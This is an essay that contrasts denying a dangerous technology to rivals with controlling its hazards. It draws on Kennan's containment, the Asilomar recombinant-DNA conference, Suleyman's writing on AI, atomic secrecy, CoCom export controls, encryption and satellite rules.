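# Containing dangerous technologies: keeping them from rivals and controlling their hazards

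## The two aims called containment, and how to tell them apart

"Containment" of a technology can refer to two different aims. One is to keep a rival from having the technology, as when a state refuses to sell advanced machine tools to an adversary or hides how it builds a weapon. The other is to keep the technology from doing harm, whoever holds it, as when a laboratory handles a dangerous virus behind air locks. Both aims call for much the same measures (secrecy, licences, limits on sales), and governments often pursue them together. But the aims can conflict, because slowing a rival may leave its version of the technology more dangerous, and making the technology safer everywhere may help the rival catch up.

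The problem has come up with nuclear weapons, encryption, genetic engineering and now artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. The Haber process for making ammonia, for example, provided both cheap fertilizer for farmers and the raw material for explosives for armies. A state can rarely ban such a technology outright without losing the benefits, so the argument is usually about who may have it and on what conditions.

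### Kennan's containment holds back a rival

The political sense of "containment" comes from George F. Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow. In a cable to Washington on 22 February 1946, he argued that Soviet leaders were deaf to reasoning but very sensitive to force, and that they usually withdrew when they met strong resistance (Kennan, 1946, *George F. Kennan's "long telegram", 1946*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, he introduced the word only in a July 1947 article for *Foreign Affairs*, where it appears in just three sentences. He signed the article "X" because he still worked for the State Department. Readers identified him almost at once as the head of its Policy Planning Staff (Wright, *Mr. "X" and Containment*), so they took the article as a guide to official thinking.

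*The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947) called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". Kennan argued that the United States had to treat the Soviet Union as "a rival, not a partner", and to answer Soviet pressure with counter-force wherever it appeared. He expected the strain to lead over time to either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power.

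Kennan wanted to contain a state's influence rather than a technology. He judged the prospects by the two sides' relative strength. The Soviet Union was still much the weaker, and he thought American policy could keep it so. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that he thought the Truman administration had made his idea more military and more belligerent than he intended. The United States and its allies applied the same logic to machines and know-how when they set up export controls to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union.

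### Laboratory containment holds in a hazard

The other sense of containment comes from biology. Merriam-Webster's dictionary, as cited by the Swiss university EPFL, dates "biocontainment" to 1966 and defines it as the containment of extremely pathogenic organisms, usually in secure facilities, to prevent accidental release. Its purpose, according to the University of North Florida's *Principles of Biosafety*, is to reduce the exposure of laboratory employees, other people and the outside environment. Laboratories use good technique and safety equipment to protect the people in the room, and further barriers to protect everyone outside it.

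The classic statement of the idea came out of a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had asked for a pause in some of this research because nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms might be. The conference had to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Its two principles were that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment, and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

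Some of the barriers were physical, such as hoods, low air pressure and restricted entry, and came in four grades of strictness. The more important barriers were biological: bacteria that needed laboratory conditions to survive, and vectors (the carriers that bring DNA into a cell) that could grow only in specified hosts. The participants wanted protection to be strictest at first and to change as methods and knowledge improved. They put off some experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and working with DNA that contained toxin genes.

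The statement does not mention rivals. From the second grade upward, it allows only laboratory personnel to enter, but this restriction is meant to keep people away from the organism. The participants also agreed that Berg, his colleagues and their peers would make the safer bacteria and vectors freely available to all interested investigators. A strategist concerned about keeping a lead would have hesitated to promise this, because the improved vectors were expected to make the method better as well as safer.

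### Suleyman joins limits on spread to limits on harm

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, brought the word to a wide readership in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book written with Michael Bhaskar. He starts by observing that inventors lose control of their inventions. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. In a passage his publisher later put online, *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the power to control technologies, restrict them and, where necessary, shut them down, from the first research to everyday use. In some circumstances it includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place.

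In an essay from the following January, *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) names both aims, writing that AI needs containment "both in its proliferation and in its negative impacts". He borrows the breadth of Kennan's effort, with roles for laws, treaties, engineering, company culture and public pressure, but not Kennan's adversary. The balance of power he has in mind is between humans and their tools, and he says outright that the project is not competitive. He would seal off rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen, but not AI in general. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported the same distinction from an interview: technology is not a Soviet-style adversary, but keeping human control of AI will take a master plan as long-range as that of the Cold War.

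Limiting the spread can make sense even without a rival to beat. *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a summary by Wiblin and Harris (2023) of a conversation with Suleyman, reports that he saw the main near-term threat as powerful capabilities reaching small groups or individuals, who could then cause catastrophic harm. AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes seemed to him a problem for perhaps a decade later.

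This account has a difficulty that comes partly from Suleyman's own claim that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and spreads. Europe had a single printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. He counts nuclear weapons as a partial and uneasy exception at best. If technologies nearly always spread, limits on who holds them can do little more than delay it, and containment has to rely mostly on measures that reduce the harm. The reviewer of *The Coming Wave* in Strategic Studies Quarterly objects that the book overstates the threat and offers containment options that Suleyman himself concedes are unrealistic, and the reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology finds the policy proposals the most problematic part of the book.

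The comparison with Kennan also does not settle which direction policy should take. The NonZero Newsletter has argued that AI requires a change in American foreign policy as large as the one Kennan brought about, but towards engagement with China.

### Three aims, and the instruments that serve them

With so much packed into one word, it is easier to argue about policy in narrower terms.

Denial is a strategy for keeping a named rival from getting or using a technology, to preserve a lead over that rival. The usual measure is lead time, which is how long the rival needs to reach a capability the leader already has.

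Hazard control aims to reduce the chance or size of harm from a technology, whoever holds it, oneself included. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts this harm by cause into accidents, misuse by malevolent actors, and structural risks, which come from changes in surrounding conditions and incentives. A race in which competing developers cut back on safety is a structural risk, because it can happen even if none of them is careless by nature or wishes anyone harm.

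Like hazard control, nonproliferation aims to reduce danger, but it does so by limiting how many actors hold a technology, on the grounds that each additional holder adds to the danger. It often lets existing holders keep the technology, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for five states.

An access restriction is a means to these aims. It is any rule or device that determines who may obtain or use a technology. It can serve any of the three, and its form seldom shows which one. Suppose that state A makes a machine for assembling viruses, and that its exporters need a licence for every sale abroad. An official whose aim is denial will refuse rival B and approve ally C, even if C's laboratories are sloppy. An official whose aim is nonproliferation will refuse both if neither has such a machine yet, and will worry less about another sale to a state that already owns ten. An official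 whose aim is hazard control will approve any buyer, including B, who trains the staff, admits inspectors and accepts a lock that blocks dangerous sequences, and will refuse C if its laboratories are sloppy. All three officials fill in the same form, so to learn what the licence is for, one has to look at whom they refuse and what would change their minds.

Actual proposals also fail to separate the two aims. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an argument for letting users reach advanced AI only through an application programming interface, a channel for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The stated purpose is to keep the technology from "malicious actors or rival states". These are separate purposes, because a developer who cared only about malicious actors could sell the service to law-abiding hospitals in the rival state, while one who cared about the rival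 would have to refuse them.

### Four tests

Officials who want a lead over rivals have good reason to talk about safety, so their stated motives are weak evidence of a policy's aim. Four questions help to classify a policy by how it works.

*Does the rule restrict the people who made it?* The scientists at Asilomar restricted their own field, deferring experiments that they and their colleagues could otherwise have done. A policy of denying a technology to rivals leaves those who adopt it free to keep developing the technology, and usually encourages them to. Kennan did ask Americans for discipline, urging them to avoid bluster and disunity, but he did so because both encouraged Moscow. The discipline was meant to help the United States compete with the Soviet Union.

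The question helps distinguish policies that look alike. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two routes to a world in which a single actor controls the most advanced AI. In an international monopoly, states deliberately place the technology under one organization, giving up some sovereignty. In a de facto hegemony, one actor's lead grows until the others cannot close it. The actors who create the arrangement accept its limits only in the first case.

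*Would it lapse if the rival made the technology safe?* If B's laboratories became as careful as any in the world, a rule that existed because B was careless would lose its justification. Berg and colleagues allowed that documented improvements in confining the bacteria could permit lighter physical barriers. A rule meant to deny B the technology would still be justified. The leader might even tighten its controls, because a rival with a reliable technology can use it sooner and more widely. Kennan's containment also had a condition for ending, but it was a change in the Soviet regime.

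A missile that never goes off by accident is safer, but it is also a better weapon. A defender of denial can therefore argue that keeping a technology from a rival is itself hazard control, because the hazard is the rival's deliberate attack. This is sometimes right. If B would use the technology to start a war that no other holder would start, keeping it from B reduces harm. But the claim must also account for what A might do with the technology, accidents on both sides, and B's response to being shut out. Counting only the damage B could do to A measures A's security, which a government can legitimately want but which is different from total harm.

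*Does an accident at home count as a failure?* In a laboratory it plainly does. The University of North Florida puts the laboratory's own employees first among the people containment protects. Under denial, an explosion at A's own plant is a misfortune but not a failure of the policy, because B is still behind. Suleyman uses the word in the laboratory sense on this question. To show that nobody has ever truly contained nuclear weapons, he cites nuclear material that disappeared in 2017 from an American government employee's car. He counts the loss as a failure of containment whether or not a foreign state gained from it. The question also helps in reading an agency's reports. If they record smuggled parts and the rival's progress but no near misses in domestic plants, the agency is probably practising denial, whatever its founding law calls the policy.

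*Does success mean a wider gap between states, or less harm in total?* This question matters most, because each of the other three can mislead on its own. Nonproliferation, for example, resembles denial on the first two questions, since it often exempts the states that wrote the rules and does not usually lapse when a newcomer proves careful. Yet its aim is to reduce total harm, and it uses the number of holders as a proxy for that harm. The proxy works as long as holders are about equally dangerous, but fails when one reckless holder is worse than two careful ones, which can easily happen with ordinary risk estimates.

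### An example with two states

The figures that follow are invented. States A and B both have a dangerous technology, and A is ahead. In any year A has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident, and B, which is less careful, has a 4% chance. If the accidents are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.04) = 1 − 0.9504 = 0.0496,

or about 5% a year. A can now do several things.

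| What A does | A's yearly risk | B's yearly risk | Joint yearly risk | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1% | 4% | about 5% | unchanged |
| Keeps B from operating the technology for a time | 1% | 0% during the delay | 1% | wider |
| Helps B to halve its risk | 1% | 2% | about 3% | unchanged |
| Races ahead and takes less care | 6% | 4% | about 10% | wider |
| Races ahead and also delays B | 6% | 0% during the delay | 6% | wider |

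Delay looks excellent here because it both cuts the joint risk by four fifths and widens the gap. Advocates of denial and of hazard control could therefore both support it. The two aims are distinct, but they need not always conflict.

Racing sets the two aims against each other, because it widens A's lead again but doubles the joint risk. A government that watched only its lead would count both cases as successes, although the risk is 1% in one and 10% in the other. Delaying B while racing is still worse than doing nothing, at 6% against 5%, even though it leaves one holder instead of two. With these figures, complete denial reduces the joint risk only if A's own risk stays below 4.96%. A government that counted only holders would also miss the benefit of halving B's risk, which cuts the joint risk by two fifths but leaves two holders.

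The table covers single years, which makes delay look better than it is, because delays end. Suppose A holds B back for five years, after which B operates the technology at its old risk of 4% a year. Over ten years the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 26%, against about 40% if A does nothing. Halving B's risk for the whole ten years gives the same 26%. Over twenty years, however, the chance is about 56% with the five-year delay and about 45% with the lasting improvement. What A and B do with the time matters more than the delay itself. If B spends the five years learning to be careful, delay reduces the risk far more than this calculation shows.

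The example makes four simplifying assumptions: all accidents are equally bad, war does not occur, B does not respond to denial by hurrying or hiding its work, and safety help to B does not speed up its programme. Each assumption is disputed in real cases, and changing any one of them can reverse the ranking.

### Two hard cases

A ban on selling a technology to terrorists is hazard control directed at misuse, with an access restriction as its instrument, even though three of the four questions point towards denial or give no answer. The ban names the people it shuts out, and whoever imposes it keeps the technology. It would not lapse if the terrorists learned to handle the material safely, since that would make them more dangerous. An accident at home has no bearing on it. But the ban succeeds by preventing attacks on anyone, and no one imposes it to stay a few years ahead of a terrorist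 group. Laboratories draw the same line on a smaller scale. EPFL, for example, separates biosafety, which guards against accidental release, from biosecurity, which guards against the theft and malicious use of dangerous agents.

A ban on supplying armed groups counts as hazard control only if it applies to all of them. If a state cuts off groups that attack its own cities but supplies groups that attack its rival's, it is competing with that rival rather than reducing total harm, even if it calls the policy hazard control.

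The reverse difficulty arises when a leader withholds a product from everyone. The leader names no rival and treats friends no better than enemies, so the policy looks like pure hazard control. But its effect depends largely on whether the leader keeps using the product. If a company judges its powerful new tool too dangerous to sell, and also stops using it until it has found a remedy, the company is bound by its own rule. If it instead keeps the tool for its own research, customers and competitors go without, the company's lead grows every month, and an accident inside the company is as likely as before, or more likely if it uses the tool more heavily. The company may sincerely fear misuse, and withholding the tool may prevent some of it, but the policy affects competitors much as denial would.

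Outsiders can learn something about a leader's aim from its terms of release. A leader concerned with the hazard can say in advance what evidence of safety would persuade it to release the product, and it loses little by sharing a remedy once it has one, as the Asilomar participants agreed to do with their safer vectors. If the leader still withholds the product after the remedy works, or keeps changing the release date in response to its nearest competitor's progress, it is more likely to be protecting its lead than controlling the hazard.

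## Keeping a technology from a rival: atomic secrecy, Cold War export controls and encryption

A government that tries to keep a technology from a rival must do several things, and failing at one can undo the others. The main cases are the atomic bomb, the machinery and computers that Western governments kept from the Soviet bloc, encryption software, and communications satellites. The United States kept the bomb to itself for four years, while some controls on machinery held for decades, so the cases give some idea of what success depends on.

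### The steps of a denial policy

In outline, the controller does six things, and each has its own way of failing.

1. Find a chokepoint, meaning an input that the rival needs and that few suppliers can provide. The controller may pick one that is scarce only because nobody has looked hard for it.
2. Bring the other suppliers into line. If one of them keeps selling, the rival buys there, and the controller's own firms have given up the trade for nothing.
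3. List the goods, designs and services that the rule covers. A short list leaves gaps, while a long one takes in so much ordinary trade that exporters and allies stop respecting it.
4. License the sales that remain. Officials have to guess what a buyer will do with a machine years from now, often with little to go on besides the exporter's own description of it.
5. Police evasion. The rival can set up front companies, ship goods through neutral countries or steal the designs, and much of this happens where the controller has no police.
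6. Revise the list. The rival develops substitutes, and last year's secret turns up in ordinary shops. If officials revise slowly, firms lose sales of goods that the rival can already get elsewhere.

Even a policy that succeeds at all six steps delays the rival only if the rival is waiting for what the controller withholds. Suppose that a country needs three years to design a bomb, four years to build the factories and two years to find ore. If it works on all three at once, it will have a bomb in four years. Denial that lengthens the search for ore to four years would not delay the bomb, but a six-year search would delay it by two years. Using spies to steal the design would not speed up the bomb, because the factories would still take four years.

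### The atomic monopoly and the world's uranium

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and remained the only country with one until 29 August 1949. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, worked in strict secrecy. Its director, General Leslie Groves, also tried to keep rivals from building a bomb by buying up the raw material.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how Groves went about it. He first had to find out how much uranium there was, so a secret survey's staff searched tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To hide the cost from Congress, the project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore and mining rights.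 A year later, the Belgian government gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to protect their own supplies from the Soviet Union.

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, put the Trust's share of uranium output from countries that were already producing at 97%. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, makes a broader claim than the original, writing that the Trust came to hold 97% of the world's known uranium. For large low-grade deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more, whatever the cost, Groves put the Trust's share at 35% and divided the rest between Russia and Argentina. He considered complete control impossible and thought Russia's ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

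Stalin disregarded them. According to Physics Today, the Soviet Union had no significant uranium mining and had located no promising deposits when Germany invaded in June 1941. After the war, Soviet geologists searched Central Asia, while most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Some of this ore held as little as 1–2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the high-grade ore under American control. By 1948, Soviet mines produced enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment.

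The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet programme, and Gordin counts it among the main causes of delay. The Soviets themselves estimated that uranium they acquired around the end of the war saved them at least a year. A lack of ore was therefore probably holding them back, and Groves had chosen the right chokepoint. But he misjudged how long the shortage would hold back a government that could take labour and machinery from an impoverished population and from occupied Europe.

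Secrecy was less successful. By September 1941, a spy in London had confirmed to the Soviet Union that Britain meant to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviet Union key information on implosion, the method of detonating a bomb by crushing its core (David Holloway, cited in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Even the Trust had a leak, through Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent in the British embassy in Washington. The bombing of Hiroshima had also made public the most useful fact about the bomb, which was that it worked.

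### Official forecasts and the Soviet test

Planners needed to know how long the American atomic monopoly would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Gordin and Steury, 2005) collects many of the forecasts made at the time.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, "more likely the latter" | 11–16 years late |
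| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | about the end of 1947 | nearly 2 years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–53 | up to 4 years late |
| US intelligence | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | nearly 4 years late |

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected the monopoly to last longer. Groves, the best informed, greatly overestimated its length. He knew about the uranium purchases, which most outsiders did not, and he knew from experience how hard the factories were to build. In 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would have needed a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints in 1945. He noted that a single plant had taken 12,000 construction drawings, according to the defence website War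 on the Rocks. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, according to the site's *(W)Archives*.

The intelligence forecasts also became less accurate with more analysis. The first official estimate was 1950 to 1953, and over the next two years the analysts moved steadily towards the later date. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the source of the 1948 figure, gives mid-1950 as the earliest date on which a bomb was "remotely possible".

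Steury describes how this happened. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3–5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers later showed wagonloads going to a Soviet uranium plant. The quantity implied as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts believed the Soviet Union did not have that much ore, so in June 1947 they concluded the programme was going badly and had fuel for no more than a small pilot reactor. A report of March 1948 also assumed that Western export restrictions were starving Soviet plants of equipment.

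The analysts based their estimates of Soviet progress on their faith in the controls, so they could not have noticed if the controls were failing. By July 1949, according to an estimate released by the National Security Archive, they had raised their figure for Soviet stocks of uranium oxide from 514 tons two years earlier to at least 1,325 tons, but still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They repeated their mid-1953 forecast on 24 August, five days before the test. The National Security Archive also cites a paper that gave the same date after the test, three days before Truman announced it.

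The low forecasts deserve only modest credit. Gordin points out that Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets down but misjudged what Stalin would do to overcome it. Forecasters also rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and many kept predicting "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

### Secrecy law and the exclusion of Britain

Congress carried wartime secrecy into peacetime with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Under section 10, nearly all data on making atomic weapons and their fuel became "restricted data", which stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. A court could sentence someone to death for disclosing this data with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended that sentence. Other provisions barred people from exporting the fuel or taking part in its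 production abroad. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes this Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

On paper, the Act was partly a hazard control measure. Its ban on exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy was to last only until Congress found that effective international safeguards against destructive use existed. The Commission also had to take material back from any user who ignored its safety standards. But the plan for international atomic control failed and Congress never made the finding, so in practice the ban served to keep the information from other nations.

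The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 even restricted sharing with Britain, an ally that had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project and pooled its efforts with the United States under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Congress had not seen that agreement when it considered the bill. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and conservative members responded by toughening the bill. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, told Winston Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had known of the agreement.

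Britain then built a bomb and tested it in October 1952. Congress had already begun to relent with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed certain restricted data to be shared with other nations, and full cooperation resumed in 1958. Britain might have wanted its own weapon anyway, but the exclusion gave it a strong reason to build one. The United States gained little from the secrecy, which had not kept Britain from becoming an independent nuclear power.

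The American lead did not grow with thermonuclear weapons either. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came only nine months after the first American one. The gap in quality was larger, because the Soviet device was a much less powerful design, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955.

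### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In late 1949 the United States, Britain and France secretly agreed to coordinate their controls on trade with the communist states. The result was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in early 1950 and grew to 17 members. Its stated aim, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), was to prevent weapon exports to the Soviet bloc and China. The members signed no treaty, but they kept one list for arms, one for nuclear goods, and an Industrial List of dual-use goods that came to include semiconductors and supercomputers.

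Every decision needed the agreement of all members. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and any other member could block the request. This gave Washington a veto over its allies' sales of listed items to the East, but Washington could not add an item to the list alone. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to cut aid to allies that traded with communist countries, but the threat weakened as Europe and Japan recovered.

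The main dispute was over how much to ban. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), distinguishes economic warfare from a strategic embargo. In economic warfare, a government withholds almost anything that would strengthen the rival's economy, because a stronger economy can support a stronger army. It would withhold pipeline equipment, for example, because the rival can spend the income from gas sales on tanks. In a strategic embargo, a government withholds only what would contribute directly to military power, such as a guidance system or a computer fast enough to design warheads.

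The United States favoured economic warfare in the early 1950s. The West Europeans, who had more trade to lose, won a shorter list of restricted goods in 1954, and CoCom operated as a strategic embargo for most of its existence. Mastanduno argues that the allies cooperated best when the list was narrow and Washington followed its own rules. The United States returned to economic warfare in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline. The allies refused, and were angrier still when they learned that American companies had sold similar equipment.

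Exceptions caused constant friction. The United States used its veto most often while its own firms competed for the contracts, which made it hard for allies to trust its decisions. Allied governments accused it of delaying their firms' deals while approving American ones. In one case, President Carter's administration refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet Union, then granted it after other members had held back from similar sales.

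Enforcement was weaker still. In the 1980s CoCom had a staff of 14 and no power to fine or sanction anyone. Soviet intelligence had thousands of officers collecting technology in the West, often through dummy companies and neutral countries. In one case they routed a restricted American computer, the VAX 11/782, through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden before the authorities intervened.

In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers between 1982 and 1984. The exporter had described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model. Western navies tracked Soviet submarines by their noise, and a more precisely cut propeller makes less of it. The US government maintained that the machines had made the submarines much harder to detect, and Congress imposed sanctions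 on the companies in 1988. The size of the damage is uncertain, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, and the American spy John Walker had told Moscow how well the US Navy could hear them. While investigating the case, Norwegian police found that the French firm Forest-Liné had also sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, suitable for aircraft fuselages and turbine blades.

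It is unclear how much CoCom achieved. In a 1982 report, the CIA estimated that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily relevant Western technology that the Soviet Union acquired. Critics can take this as proof that the controls leaked, but defenders can answer that the Soviets would hardly have gone to such trouble for goods they could buy. Stolen machines also came with unreliable manuals and no help from the maker, and they were already ageing when they arrived. In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained that CoCom had "bled white" East–West relations, which at least suggests that the controls hurt the Soviet Union.

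But the Soviet bloc was also bad at using the technology it had. Scholars of the period blame central planning, interference with science and the habit of copying Western designs, and some give these more weight than the embargo. No one can know how the bloc would have fared without CoCom, but the evidence fits the view that the controls made Soviet computers and precision machinery later, more expensive and less reliable, and that the Soviet system caused much of the remaining lag. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, mention American controls on high-performance computers from the 1970s, a field where the Soviet Union never caught up.

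CoCom disbanded on 31 March 1994, after its members lost their common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more member states and lets each decide what to export. As *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* explains, no member can veto another's sale.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, when the market for encryption was almost entirely military, the United States put it on its list of munitions and coordinated the controls through CoCom. The controls were meant to keep strong codes from foreign governments whose messages American intelligence wanted to read.

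The policy became harder to sustain as civilians found uses for encryption. By the 1960s banks wanted it to protect money transfers, and in 1975 the government itself published a standard for commercial use. Officials handled the resulting exports case by case, which was workable while encryption came in machines from a few large companies such as IBM.

Personal computers ended that. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program that gave ordinary users strong encryption, and copies spread over the internet. Supporters later published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages. Every other way of denying a technology to a rival depends on the buyer needing something from a supplier, but a PGP user needed only one copy and could then supply it to others.

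The government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad by limiting the length of keys in exported programs. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the government made it easy to export programs with 40-bit keys, while programs sold in the United States often used 128 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

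Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, therefore offered an American edition with strong encryption and an international edition with weak encryption. The American edition was so awkward to obtain that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. The rule left American shoppers and banks with poor protection, while the foreign governments it was aimed at could still get strong encryption by using PGP or writing their own.

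Software companies complained of lost sales, and civil libertarians went to court, arguing that the rules restricted free speech. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Exporters could sell products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The government dropped that condition in 1999, and in 2000 it removed most limits on key length for retail products. Some controls remain, including those on military encryption and on sales to a few embargoed states.

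### Satellites and the incentive to design out American parts

Encryption spread despite controls because it was easy to copy. Satellites are large, expensive and hard to make, and controls on them faced a different problem. American firms led the world market for communications satellites in the 1990s. After reviews of rocket accidents in China, Congress required the government to treat these satellites and their parts as munitions from March 1999.

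After the change, one controlled American part could bring a whole European satellite under US licensing, and the US government would not license a launch on a Chinese rocket. As Khlaaf and colleagues explain, the ordinary export rules can apply to a foreign-made product if at least 25% of it is controlled American content, but the munitions rules had no such threshold.

Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began to sell satellites advertised as free of these parts. A Chinese rocket carried one of them, Chinasat-6B, into orbit in July 2007. American components had been a selling point, but the rules made them a liability even for buyers with no connection to China.

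American officials later found that some of the components advertised as non-American had come from the United States, and Thales Alenia dropped the product line in 2013. American firms also lost market share after 1999, but a slump in orders and stronger European competition contributed, so the rules cannot account for all of the loss. A law that took effect in January 2013 let the president relax the controls, and in 2014 most commercial satellites went back to the Commerce Department's list, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

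### Farrell and Newman on chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman give a general theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). As an economic network for payments or data grows, newcomers tend to connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, until most traffic passes through a few of them. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions able to use that authority. It can monitor what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut a rival off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

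Their leading example of a cut-off is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments across borders. In 2012, it disconnected Iranian banks under European rules adopted after strong American pressure. Iran had no comparable network to join. A state with influence over the one system that all banks use can do this without owning most of the world's banks.

The theory also implies that using a chokepoint can weaken it. Everyone who watches a state use one learns that the same thing could happen to them, which gives friends as well as enemies a reason to develop alternatives. Suppose that a European manufacturer can buy an American part for €1 million or develop a local one for €1.3 million, and that a refused export licence would cost it €30 million. The local part is worth the extra €300,000 if the chance of a refusal is above 1%, since 1% of €30 million is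 €300,000. One well-publicized refusal can convince many buyers at once that the risk is high enough to justify switching, and governments may then subsidize the new supplier for reasons of their own.

A controller therefore has a difficult choice about when to use the chokepoint. If it never does, the rival gets the technology, but if it does so early, over something minor, it encourages the substitutes that will make the next use fail. This argument gives little indication of how quickly substitutes will appear. A new supplier of satellite parts took a few years to emerge, but replacing a product that rests on decades of specialized experience could take far longer. The US government is counting on that delay with its controls on AI chips.

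### What makes denial last

These cases differ most in how much a single leak gives away. One copy of PGP gave the recipient the whole technology. Fuchs's information was among the most valuable that a spy has ever passed on, but the Soviet Union still needed ore and factories. A smuggled milling machine provided only that machine. Physical goods can be kept from a rival for longer than ideas can, especially if they take a whole industry to make.

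Whether the rival must catch up once or repeatedly also matters. A bomb of the 1945 type can still destroy a city, so the Soviet Union had what it most needed once its first test succeeded. Computers improved so quickly that a stolen one was soon behind the model in Western shops, and the Soviets had to steal again. A technology that needs a steady supply of parts, repairs or new versions gives the controller repeated chances to withhold something, so Iran's banks felt the loss of SWIFT at once, while a shipyard that already had its milling machines could keep using them.

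A state that wants to keep a technology from a rival also needs its allies to keep cooperating. CoCom lasted for more than four decades because its members feared the same enemy and because its narrower list of controlled goods spared most of their trade. A large civilian market makes controls harder to maintain. It gives exporters more to lose and rivals more places to buy, and it funds the research that produces substitutes. Controls on encryption weakened at each stage as its use spread from armies to banks to everyone with a web browser.

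A controller cannot tell from any of this how much a determined rival will spend or sacrifice. Groves's uranium policy targeted a scarce material with few suppliers, and allies cooperated, but it still failed within four years because the Soviet Union would spend or sacrifice almost anything. The rival targeted by the computer embargo also wanted the technology, but money and coercion were poor substitutes for a working electronics industry.

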